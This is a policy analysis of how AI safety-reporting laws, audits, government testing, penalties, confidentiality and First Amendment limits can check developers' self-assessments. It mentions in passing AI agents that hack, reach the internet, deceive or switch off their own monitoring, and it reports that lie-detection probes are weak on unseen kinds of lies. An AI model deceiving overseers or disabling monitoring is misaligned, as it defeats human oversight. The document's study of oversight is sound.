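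The programme's own reputation may be better than the evidence justifies. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* argues that the "aura" of its success leads people to assume that similar rules will work equally well. People who cite the programme in favour of AI reporting are citing a rule that requires factories to report quantities of named chemicals, not to say whether they are safe.

### What made the difference

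In nearly every failure, someone already held a fact that contradicted the official judgement, so better data alone doesn't separate the successes from the failures. German banks had new default figures every year, NASA had the eroded seals, a Boeing employee knew about the sensor problem, and anyone could have counted Alyeska's dispersant. But either the fact never reached the regulator, or nobody had to change the judgement because of it. With reactors, by contrast, outsiders compared the estimates with recorded events, and the regulator publicly withdrew its support when an estimate proved unreliable.

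What a company gains from reporting a lower figure also matters. Under Basel II, every cut in a bank's default estimates reduced the capital it had to hold. A factory that reported fewer pounds of toxic releases got better publicity, which gave it a reason to shade the numbers, but its legal duties mostly stayed the same. The toxic-release programme could therefore tolerate weak checking better than Basel II could.

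In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Companies more often left gaps in their security where the requirements, verification or enforcement were weak, or where overseers had limited capacity.

### The same routes in AI law

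Existing AI laws contain versions of all four routes:

| Route | Provisions that open it | Older parallel |
|---|---|---|
| **A law refers to the company's judgement** | SB 53 and the RAISE Act enforce frameworks whose thresholds the developer sets and applies; some incidents count only if they show a materially higher catastrophic risk | Banks' default estimates; Boeing's label for MCAS |
| **Filing brings legal protection** | SB 53 exempts reasonable good-faith statements about risk; EU developers can use the Code of Practice to show compliance | Rating agencies' exemption from liability |
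| **An agency publishes it without comment** | California's yearly summary of incident reports, from 2027 | Toxic-release figures |
| **The regulator has little else** | SB 53 doesn't require anyone to review the internal-use summaries; neither California nor New York requires a compliance audit | The FAA's office of 47; Alaska's approval of the spill plan |

The most serious of these is the law's reliance on developers' own thresholds. A company saves money and time by judging its model to be below a threshold, as a bank saved capital with a lower default estimate. The German study suggests checking what a company tells its regulator against what it tells people who use the estimate for other purposes. Anthropic, for example, told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but told prospective investors that it might imminently meet the related threshold. Both statements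 can be true, but an official who had read only the first would have been less likely to ask for the underlying figures.

SB 53's rule on deceptive models has the same weakness as the FAA's reliance on Boeing's label for MCAS, because the developer's own view of the risk helps determine whether the state learns of an episode. California's yearly summary for 2026 might then omit the Hugging Face hack, and a reader could take the omission as an official finding that little had gone wrong.

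The FRONTIER Act would create something closer to a credit rating, a verifier's certificate that a developer's safeguards are "acceptable". Insurers, courts and government buyers might start to rely on it. Congress could limit this reliance by stating in the bill that a certificate is not evidence of safety for any other legal purpose, which would be much easier than removing references to certificates from dozens of rules later.

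### Where the comparison is weak

These cases are a biased sample, because investigators write long reports about companies whose assurances failed, while few people study the many assurances that held up. The cases show how over-trust happens but not how common it is, so they can't establish that AI developers' assessments are generally wrong.

AI also lacks the long records that eventually corrected the other estimates. Banks could count defaults among thousands of firms, and NASA could have used nearly 2,900 rocket flights. AI developers have only smaller failures to count, although they run so many agents that they could collect more near misses in a month than the nuclear industry did in a decade. But to use the reactor method, someone would have to estimate how likely each escape or deception was to end in disaster. Nuclear engineers can estimate this because they know which pumps and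 valves must fail before a fault melts the core, but nobody has a comparable diagram of what must fail before a model's misbehavior causes a disaster.

A developer's track record may also become outdated quickly. The FAA spent about ten months comparing its checks with Boeing's, on aircraft whose designs hardly changed in that time. AI developers often replace their best model in less time, and good results from the old model are only limited evidence about the new one.

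## Checking what developers report

Officials have five main ways to check what a developer reports. They can compare the company's filings with each other, inspect its records, hear from its staff, rely on an outside auditor, or test the model themselves. The table lists these checks roughly from weakest to strongest, but the order depends on the item being checked. For example, a government test can measure how well a model answers virology questions, but it won't show whether an agent got onto the internet in June.

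| Check | What it can confirm | Access needed | Data needed | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparing filings** | Compute, dates, incident totals, changes to frameworks | None beyond the filings | Every filing, in a common format | Almost none |
| **Retained records** | Compute, test scores, agents' permissions, incident dates, kept and broken promises | Logs and approval records | A random sample, plus anything a tip points to | Little for a sample, a lot for a full search |
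| **Staff who speak up** | Skipped tests, unreported incidents, dissent over forecasts | A safe way to reach the agency | What the employee knows | None |
| **Outside audit** | Most of the above, and how well safeguards work | Records, staff and the model, sometimes including its internals | Up to thousands of model responses per question | Small for analysing responses, large for long agent tests |
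| **Government tests** | What the model can do and how it behaves under test | The exact model, with and without safeguards | Secret test questions | Enough for hundreds of attempts per task |

None of these can confirm a forecast that catastrophe is unlikely, only the facts it depends on.

### Filings and records

An official can compare a developer's filings without its cooperation. Suppose a developer's quarterly incident report gives 40 million agent runs, while its monitoring figures cover 5 million transcripts a week, or 65 million for the quarter. One run may produce several transcripts, or the incident report may have left out a platform. The official can't tell which, but she knows to ask about the difference. She can check reported compute against chips and electricity in the same way. The FRONTIER Act would help a little by requiring developers to make the summaries in their transparency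 reports machine-readable, so that software could do the comparing.

A developer that wants to mislead can make its filings consistent with each other, since it writes all of them. Records are harder to fake because people and machines create them during ordinary work, before anyone knows which ones an inspector will want. If 5% of a company's test records are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^60). But if the company has hidden one damaging transcript among 100,000, the same sample has a 0.06% chance of including it. Inspectors can therefore use random samples to detect widespread falsification, but they need a full search or a tip to find a single hidden event.

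Anyone checking a developer's report needs the underlying records to still exist. The U.S. House version of the FRONTIER Act requires developers to keep redacted passages, audit reports and the material a verifier used for an assessment for at least five years. It has no general requirement to keep training logs or test transcripts, so a company could delete any logs or transcripts that no verifier used.

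With each report, the developer could file a cryptographic hash of every relevant log so that inspectors can detect later edits. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents, and it no longer matches if anyone changes a single character of the file. An inspector who later obtains the log can confirm within seconds that it is the same file. Filing the hashes takes little effort and reveals almost nothing about the logs. A matching hash doesn't prove that the log was accurate or complete to begin with.

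### Staff who can speak up

If a company decided not to run a test, it may have left no record of that decision, but some of its employees will know. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company.

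California's AI law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor would not qualify, and an engineer who notices something alarming while training a model may not either. The state's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous decision may be legal. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the weakness to late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" seems too strong, since the safety staff the law covers are the most likely to know about a skipped test.

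A dispute at OpenAI exposed another gap. By 9 October 2026, the company had dismissed three safety researchers, who accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)) and that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026)).

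Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Any company has good reason to control who shares its secrets, but it could use the same rules to punish an employee for being frank with an evaluator. SB 53 would do little to help that employee, even if it covers her job, because it doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators. A law that relies on evaluators should protect employees who answer their questions and require the company to write down in advance what staff may not share. The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on evaluators but has no whistleblower section.

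### How much an auditor needs to see

Developers and auditors have argued for years about how much access an audit requires. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied the size of each probe, the number of the model's responses it received, and its access to the model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next.

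One task was to estimate how differently a simple model treats two groups of people. Access to the model's internals hardly improved the estimates. For larger probes, increasing the number of responses from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the answer depends on averages of the model's outputs, which an outsider can already see.

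Goyal and colleagues also tested whether probes could catch a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They scored probes by the chance that they would rate a random faked response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of the probe's size or the number of responses it had. Full access raised the average score to roughly 0.69. An auditor with only a customer's access to a model may therefore be unable to detect this kind of cheating, and one with full access will still miss a lot of it.

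The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On average, probes given 3,000 responses but no access to the models' internals scored 0.90. Probes that also had the activations of a single layer scored 0.92 with only 100 responses and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing, so a company that won't open its whole model could share one layer's activations, and an auditor could still detect lies almost as well.

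However, these probes were tested on the same kind of lie they were trained on. On that kind, with full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 across the models. On kinds that weren't in their training data, the average fell to 0.67, and extra access or data sometimes made the results worse. The lower figure is more relevant because an auditor of a frontier model won't know in advance how it might lie. A regulator shouldn't accept "our auditor's lie detector found nothing" as strong evidence.

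Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the access, data and computing for each audit task, instead of access alone. That is good advice, but their numbers don't transfer directly to frontier audits. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs. They measured computing by the size of the probe, so their finding that more computing rarely helps catch lies can't be used to estimate the cost of running thousands of long agent tests. They also didn't study logs or interviews, which an auditor needs for most reporting items, including those that activations can't show, such as when staff discovered an incident.

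Auditors often get much less than any of this. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack, by METR. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The hack involved more than 17,000 actions, so each researcher would have had to read over 900 a day to cover them all. An investigation like that can establish particular facts but can't rule out other problems.

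### Verifiers that developers pay

The FRONTIER Act would give auditors far more authority. Each year, outside auditors would check whether large developers had "substantially complied" with their own safety frameworks. The very largest developers would also have to retain licensed verifiers, who would judge whether safeguards are adequate, including for internal use.

These verifiers could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, they would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. They would also have to describe any material limit on what they saw. If a verifier concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend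 the model.

The weak point is that the developer would choose its verifier and, since the bill provides no other source of money, presumably pay it. Only a handful of companies would be large enough to need a verifier, so one that found too many problems could lose a large share of its income. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill bans financial interests between auditor and developer, as well as fees that depend on the result. It sets no such terms for verifiers, leaving their conflict-of-interest rules to a regulation due within 180 days. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, which is hard to reconcile with depending on that industry's fees. The bill also does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one.

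Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show how much an auditor's independence can matter. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment mattered by itself.

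Congress could copy most of this. The bill already lets the Under Secretary recheck a verifier's findings by ordering an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" them. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the Under Secretary could assign verifiers. Frequent random reassignment wouldn't work well, since a verifier may need months to learn how a company operates. But a fixed term of about three years that the developer can't cut short would remove much of the pressure on the verifier.

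The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury that a verifier caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because one mistake could otherwise bankrupt a verifier and few firms would take the work. But the bill sets no fine for a verifier that knowingly misrepresents its findings, so the main threat is losing its licence. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This is a clever way to encourage verifiers to report problems in writing, but it works only if someone discovers that the safeguards are inadequate.

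### The White House accord

While the bill waits in Congress, six companies have promised a lighter version of the same thing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

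The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

In December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is softer, as each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by the same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

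An official can easily check whether a company has signed a contract with an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also don't specify what the auditors may see, how independent they must be, or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings. Oddly, a company may also hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against.

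The accord's best feature is that it could put auditors inside all six companies long before Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028. If the auditors get proper access, Congress could learn from their experience before it writes permanent rules.

### Who controls the findings

An auditor's findings are of little use to an official if the company can remove the important ones. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might carry secrets to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

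In public, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". These statements don't strictly contradict the private requests, because a company can let evaluators reach any conclusion and still delete the evidence for it. Another person told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk.

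Developers reasonably fear leaks, and barring evaluators from working for two rivals at once is a fair response. Having employees watch evaluators is worse, because staff will be less candid if a colleague is in the room. Evaluators should be able to interview staff alone.

The FRONTIER Act deals sensibly with the dispute over redactions. The verifier's full report goes to the government, the developer redacts only the public copy, and the Under Secretary must rule within 30 days if an official challenges a redaction as too broad. Under the accord, no outsider can rule on a developer's redactions.

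### Tests the government runs itself

Government tests are the best check on reported evaluation results because the developer neither picks nor pays the tester. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, reported that all five models in one set of its cybersecurity tests broke the rules in some runs. A regulator can strengthen this check by waiting until the developer has filed its results before choosing which ones to repeat.

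Tests that repeat each task hundreds of times can be expensive. Fifty tasks with 300 attempts each make 15,000 runs. If a run costs $20 in computing, the test costs $300,000, which any national government can afford. If each run takes an agent many hours and costs $1,000, the bill is $15 million per model. The agency could save money by making 300 attempts only at the most dangerous tasks, or the law could require developers to supply the computing.

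If the government tests a model on the developer's computers, the developer's staff may be able to read the secret questions. The government could run the model on its own machines instead, but then it would hold a copy of the weights that a thief might steal. For most tests, the government should probably use the developer's computers, strictly ban the developer from keeping or reading the questions, and replace the questions often. A few classified tests may justify the greater risk of moving the weights.

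A government tester also needs to be independent of the rest of the government. The federal testing centre in the Commerce Department is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reports that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and describes this as raising concerns about the centre's independence. The White House negotiated the accord, so a bad result for one of the six signatories would embarrass the administration as well as the company, though the request isn't evidence that anyone has changed a test result.

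The centre's access to models depends on voluntary agreements, which a developer could end if it disliked the results. Congress could fix both problems by giving the centre a legal right to test frontier models, a director with a fixed term, and a duty to send its results to Congress and the White House at the same time.

### Making concealment cost more than it saves

Checks deter a company only if getting caught is expensive. Suppose a developer can save $50 million by hiding a bad test result, perhaps because it avoids delaying a release, and has a one in five chance of getting caught. Hiding the result pays unless:

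chance of getting caught × fine > amount saved

If a company would save $50 million by committing a violation and has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $250 million ($50 million ÷ 0.2) to deter it. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is $200,000. Better inspections wouldn't close this gap, because even a company that was certain to be caught would pay $1 million to save $50 million. The state could try to count one episode as several violations, but it would need more than 250.

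The FRONTIER Act has the same $1 million maximum but counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A company that hid the result for 90 days would risk a fine of up to $90 million, and its expected fine would be $18 million. It would have to hide the result for more than 250 days before the expected fine was large enough to deter it. The EU's AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, enough to deter the concealment in this example if the regulator imposed all of it.

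Reputational damage probably deters companies more than SB 53's fines do, but it is smallest when the public finds the concealment hard to understand, such as when a company runs a test with too few attempts. A rule requiring a named executive to sign each report, with personal penalties for knowingly lying, would cover some of those cases.

Combining checks also lowers the fine needed to deter concealment. If all five kinds of check operated, each with an independent one in five chance of catching the concealment, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The necessary fine would fall to about $74 million. In practice the checks overlap, since inspectors and auditors read many of the same logs, so the fine would be between $74 million and $250 million.

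Large fines give a company that is already hiding something a reason to stay silent. Under a daily penalty, a developer that confesses on day 100 risks a $100 million fine, but if it stays silent, it still has a four in five chance of paying nothing. The law should therefore offer a large reduction to a company that comes forward before it is caught, and make the reduction smaller the longer the company waits.

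## Deciding who sees a report and what the law allows

A reporting law also has to specify who can read the reports, because the same incident report could help one company fix a weakness and help a thief exploit it at another.

| Reader | What they can do with a report | What they should get | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The public** | Find errors and compare companies | Test results, frameworks and their changes, incident summaries after a delay | Help for attackers and rivals |
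| **One agency** | Inspect, investigate or seek a fine | Everything | Nobody notices if it leaves reports unread |
| **Other governments** | Warn their own hospitals and power companies | Incidents that cross borders, and notices that a model may have reached the highest danger level | More copies for a thief to steal |
| **Other developers** | Fix the same weakness | How a failure happened, without release dates or research plans | A race to catch up, or collusion |
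| **Vetted researchers** | Check the reasoning behind a result | Transcripts and logs, on secure computers | Whoever vets them may choose friendly ones |

AI laws leave out vetted researchers more often than any other readers. The EU's Digital Services Act gives them a way to study data held by the largest online platforms, but SB 53 has no similar provision.

### What publication gains and costs

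Outsiders reading public documents have found many of the faults in developers' reporting. A watchdog noticed that OpenAI's system cards lacked the promised risk tiers, and Zhu found unannounced changes by comparing old and new frameworks. Suppose an agency's reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting a flaw in a report, and 20 outsiders each have a 10% chance. If the outsiders work independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The real figure would be lower because outsiders share blind spots, and zero if the developer had redacted the flawed passage.

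Companies most often object that publication would expose their trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI told a court that a California law on training data would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). That seems exaggerated, since the law requires only high-level summaries and accepts rough figures. The objection is much stronger against publishing how a company trains its models or monitors its agents. Publishing monitoring methods would also help attackers.

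Companies may also be less candid in public. Anthropic, for example, was franker in its private risk report than in the public version about how much AI had sped up its research, so officials need the private version.

Most of the harms from publishing a report shrink with time. A description of a security flaw is dangerous until the developer fixes the flaw, and a training plan is worth little to a rival once the model is on sale. A law could therefore require the government to keep sensitive reports secret for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and then publish them, except for any passage the developer shows would still do harm.

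### What the states keep secret

California exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports from its public-records law. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, exempts the whole report, even if its contents are harmless. New York also exempts incident reports, and its first anonymised yearly summary is not due until 2028, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). New Yorkers could therefore wait a year or more to learn of an incident in January 2027, and the summary may not name the company.

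SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But the state doesn't automatically receive the full text, and SB 53, unlike the FRONTIER Act, has no quick procedure for challenging a redaction.

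The rules on sharing have a bigger gap. After strongly considering the risks, California may pass incident and whistleblower reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". That list leaves out other states, foreign governments, other developers and the victims. The permission to share also doesn't cover the internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. If a summary showed that a company's agents could switch off their own monitoring, the official who read it would have no clear authority to warn even the federal testing centre. Legislators should let the state share any filing with a government body that will protect it equally well, and warn other developers after removing commercial details.

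### The unpublished federal framework

The White House has kept secret both its review rules and what companies file under them. President Trump's June order on advanced AI led to a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release, and officials finished it by 1 August. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They argue that secrecy favours the biggest companies, which can prepare for a review while everyone else has to guess what it involves.

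Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress. That claim goes further than the public evidence, since the framework is officially voluntary. But outsiders can't tell how voluntary it is in practice without seeing it.

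The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October, despite an agreement with the group the month before, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Its grounds included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by early November.

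The government can easily defend keeping some of this material secret. Twenty-eight of the records are messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" may use a model before release, and the government says it drew those names from confidential customer lists. Withholding the entire seven-page framework is harder to defend. The government says it can't separate any part that would be safe to release. If so, it can't even reveal which models the framework covers or what their developers agree to do, and outsiders need those facts to judge whether a company has complied.

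The refusal still produced a useful list, called a Vaughn index, which gives each withheld record's date, length, type and legal ground for withholding. Outsiders learned from the index that the framework is a finished document and that the only record the government listed on its legal authority is a draft executive order from May. State agencies should publish a similar index of the confidential reports they receive. The public could then see when a quarterly summary was missing, even though the summaries would stay secret.

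### Whether secrecy makes over-trust worse

Secret self-assessments mislead fewer people because fewer people read them. Developers can also be franker in them, as Anthropic was in its private estimate. But their few readers have the power to act, and nobody else can point out what those readers have missed. METR found flaws in Anthropic's February risk report because it could read it. If a developer files a similar argument only with a state emergency office, its flaws may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

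Confidentiality is most dangerous when an official publicly vouches for a filing that outsiders can't read. A statement such as "we have reviewed the company's confidential assessment and have no concerns" puts the government's authority behind the company's judgement and gives critics nothing to examine. An agency should make such a statement only if it also publishes what it checked, what it didn't check and who did the work.

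An agency that receives a confidential forecast should have a second reader review it if the forecast could affect a decision. The second reader could be another agency or a vetted researcher, and should write down any disagreement before talking to the first reader. Two readers are much better than one, though still a poor substitute for open criticism.

### How courts judge compelled reports

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak, so a company can ask a court to block a law that forces it to report. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome can depend on which of three tests the court applies.

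The court first asks whether the required statement is commercial speech. The narrowest definition covers only speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, but courts have also included speech such as product warnings in shops. If the statement isn't commercial, the strictest test usually applies. If it is, the court asks whether it is "purely factual and uncontroversial".

| Required statement | Test | What the government must show | Usual result |
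|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial** | *Zauderer* (1985) | A reasonable link to a substantial public interest, without an undue burden | The law survives |
| **Other commercial speech** | *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Hard to predict |
| **Not commercial** | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it | The law falls |

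The lenient test comes from a case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that they might still owe court costs.

Since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices in crisis pregnancy centres, companies have argued more successfully that a required statement is controversial. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists disagree at least as much about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a state that made developers print a state-written warning about one would probably lose in court.

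### The two rulings of 2024

Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show how it treats compelled opinions.

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law that made social media companies report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The trial judge had upheld it under *Zauderer* because companies only had to describe policies they already had, but the appeals court blocked those parts of the law. It accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, but held that its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them are not. It didn't decide whether the state could require companies to file their terms of service and explain in general how they enforce them.

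The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI reporting because it concerned companies' own assessments of risk. Before a company launched an online service that children were likely to use, the law at issue required it to assess whether the service could expose them to harmful material and to write a plan to reduce the risk. The court applied strict scrutiny and concluded that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that a company can't estimate the chance that a child will see harmful material without first giving an opinion on what is harmful.

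California pointed out that the reports were confidential. The court replied that the First Amendment may apply even when a company has to disclose information only to the government. It added that confidentiality might help show that a law was narrowly drawn, but would also make the law less effective at informing the public.

But the judges left AI regulators some room to require reports. They contrasted the risk assessments with a rule requiring companies to report how many privacy requests they receive, counts they called purely factual. They wrote that a duty to report other types of risk "might not create a problem", because their objection was to making companies judge what speech is harmful.

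### Cases since then

California's law on training data, AB 2013, is now the main test of how the First Amendment applies to AI disclosure laws. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted work. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his opinion. He held that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, which the Supreme Court has mostly used for misleading advertisements. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

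The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). If the court agrees with Judge Bernal about the test, requiring even plainly factual reports will be harder to defend than legislators used to expect. The state would have to show that each required item serves a purpose, which is a legal reason to keep the record of which decision each item informs.

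Two California climate laws offer the closest comparison between facts and forecasts. SB 253 requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report how climate change threatens their finances. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261, but not SB 253, while it considered an appeal. The trial judge had applied the lenient test to SB 253 because it demands factual, quantitative information (FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*). The Ninth Circuit may have drawn the same distinction, but Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025) cautions that the court's brief order left its reasoning unclear. At the hearing in January 2026, the judges asked where to draw the line between standardised data and narratives that depend on judgement (FBT Gibbons' *After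 Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026)).

### What this means for AI reports

Training compute, test scores and incident dates are the easiest disclosures to defend legally, because they are facts about a product or an event and reporting them doesn't express a view. A duty to run a named test is even easier to defend, because it mostly regulates what the company does rather than what it says.

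Courts could rule either way on mandatory risk forecasts. California could argue that SB 53 covers the dangers of a company's own product, not other people's speech, and that mass death is not a politically loaded category like misinformation. A developer could reply that a forecast is not "purely factual", and that the state is forcing the company to express its opinions in the state's terms, which the judges in *X Corp.* disliked. Because a probability is still an opinion, the scored predictions that would be most useful to a regulator carry the same legal risk.

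SB 53's rule on changes to safety frameworks has a similar weakness. It requires a developer to publish its justification for each material change, and the *X Corp.* judges protected reasons from compelled disclosure. Requiring a redline and a list of changes instead would be legally safer and more informative.

Reports on internal use are among the most valuable items, but they are hard to describe as commercial speech because a model that the company doesn't sell has no customers. A court might still uphold a duty to report the facts confidentially, because governments have long required private filings such as tax returns and accident reports. A legislature should still explain in the statute why inspectors need each fact, in case the state has to meet a stricter test.

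A regulator can often get a company's opinions in other ways. It can require the company to keep its internal estimates and then demand them during an investigation. Courts routinely allow such demands, which don't force anyone to form a new opinion. The regulator can also invite voluntary forecasts or ask for forecasts in contracts to buy AI for government use, although the US Constitution limits such contract conditions too. The Constitution doesn't bind European regulators, so the EU's AI Office could try compulsory forecasts first.

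Drafters should put requirements to report facts and requirements to report forecasts in separate sections of a law, and make each enforceable without the other. The trial judge in *NetChoice* blocked the whole children's law, mainly because companies' right to fix violations before a lawsuit depended on the risk-report requirement, which she had found unconstitutional.

### If Congress overrides the states

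The FRONTIER Act would stop states from regulating frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In their summary, the sponsors list the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. States would keep their general laws, so California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably have gone ahead under the bill. States would also keep their rules on protecting children and on their own purchases of AI.

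This override, called pre-emption, could outlast the federal duties meant to replace the state ones. The bill's reporting duties face the same First Amendment tests as California's, and the bill doesn't make the override depend on those duties surviving. When part of a law is unconstitutional, courts normally remove that part and keep the rest, unless Congress clearly wouldn't have wanted the rest alone. A judge might well decide that Congress never meant to block state reporting rules without replacing them. But developers would argue that Congress wanted one national rule or none, and states might be unable to enforce their laws for years while the courts decided.

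A partial loss is more likely than a total one. Suppose a court struck down only the duty to publish the results of risk assessments, because it compels opinions. California might want to respond with a narrower law requiring developers to disclose test scores and the number of attempts, which would have a better chance in court. The override would still forbid that law, because test scores are a matter of transparency.

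Congress could prevent this with one sentence: "A state law on a subject is displaced only while a federal duty on that subject is in force." It should add that if a court suspends a federal duty, the state duty takes effect again the same day, so that developers always have to report to someone.
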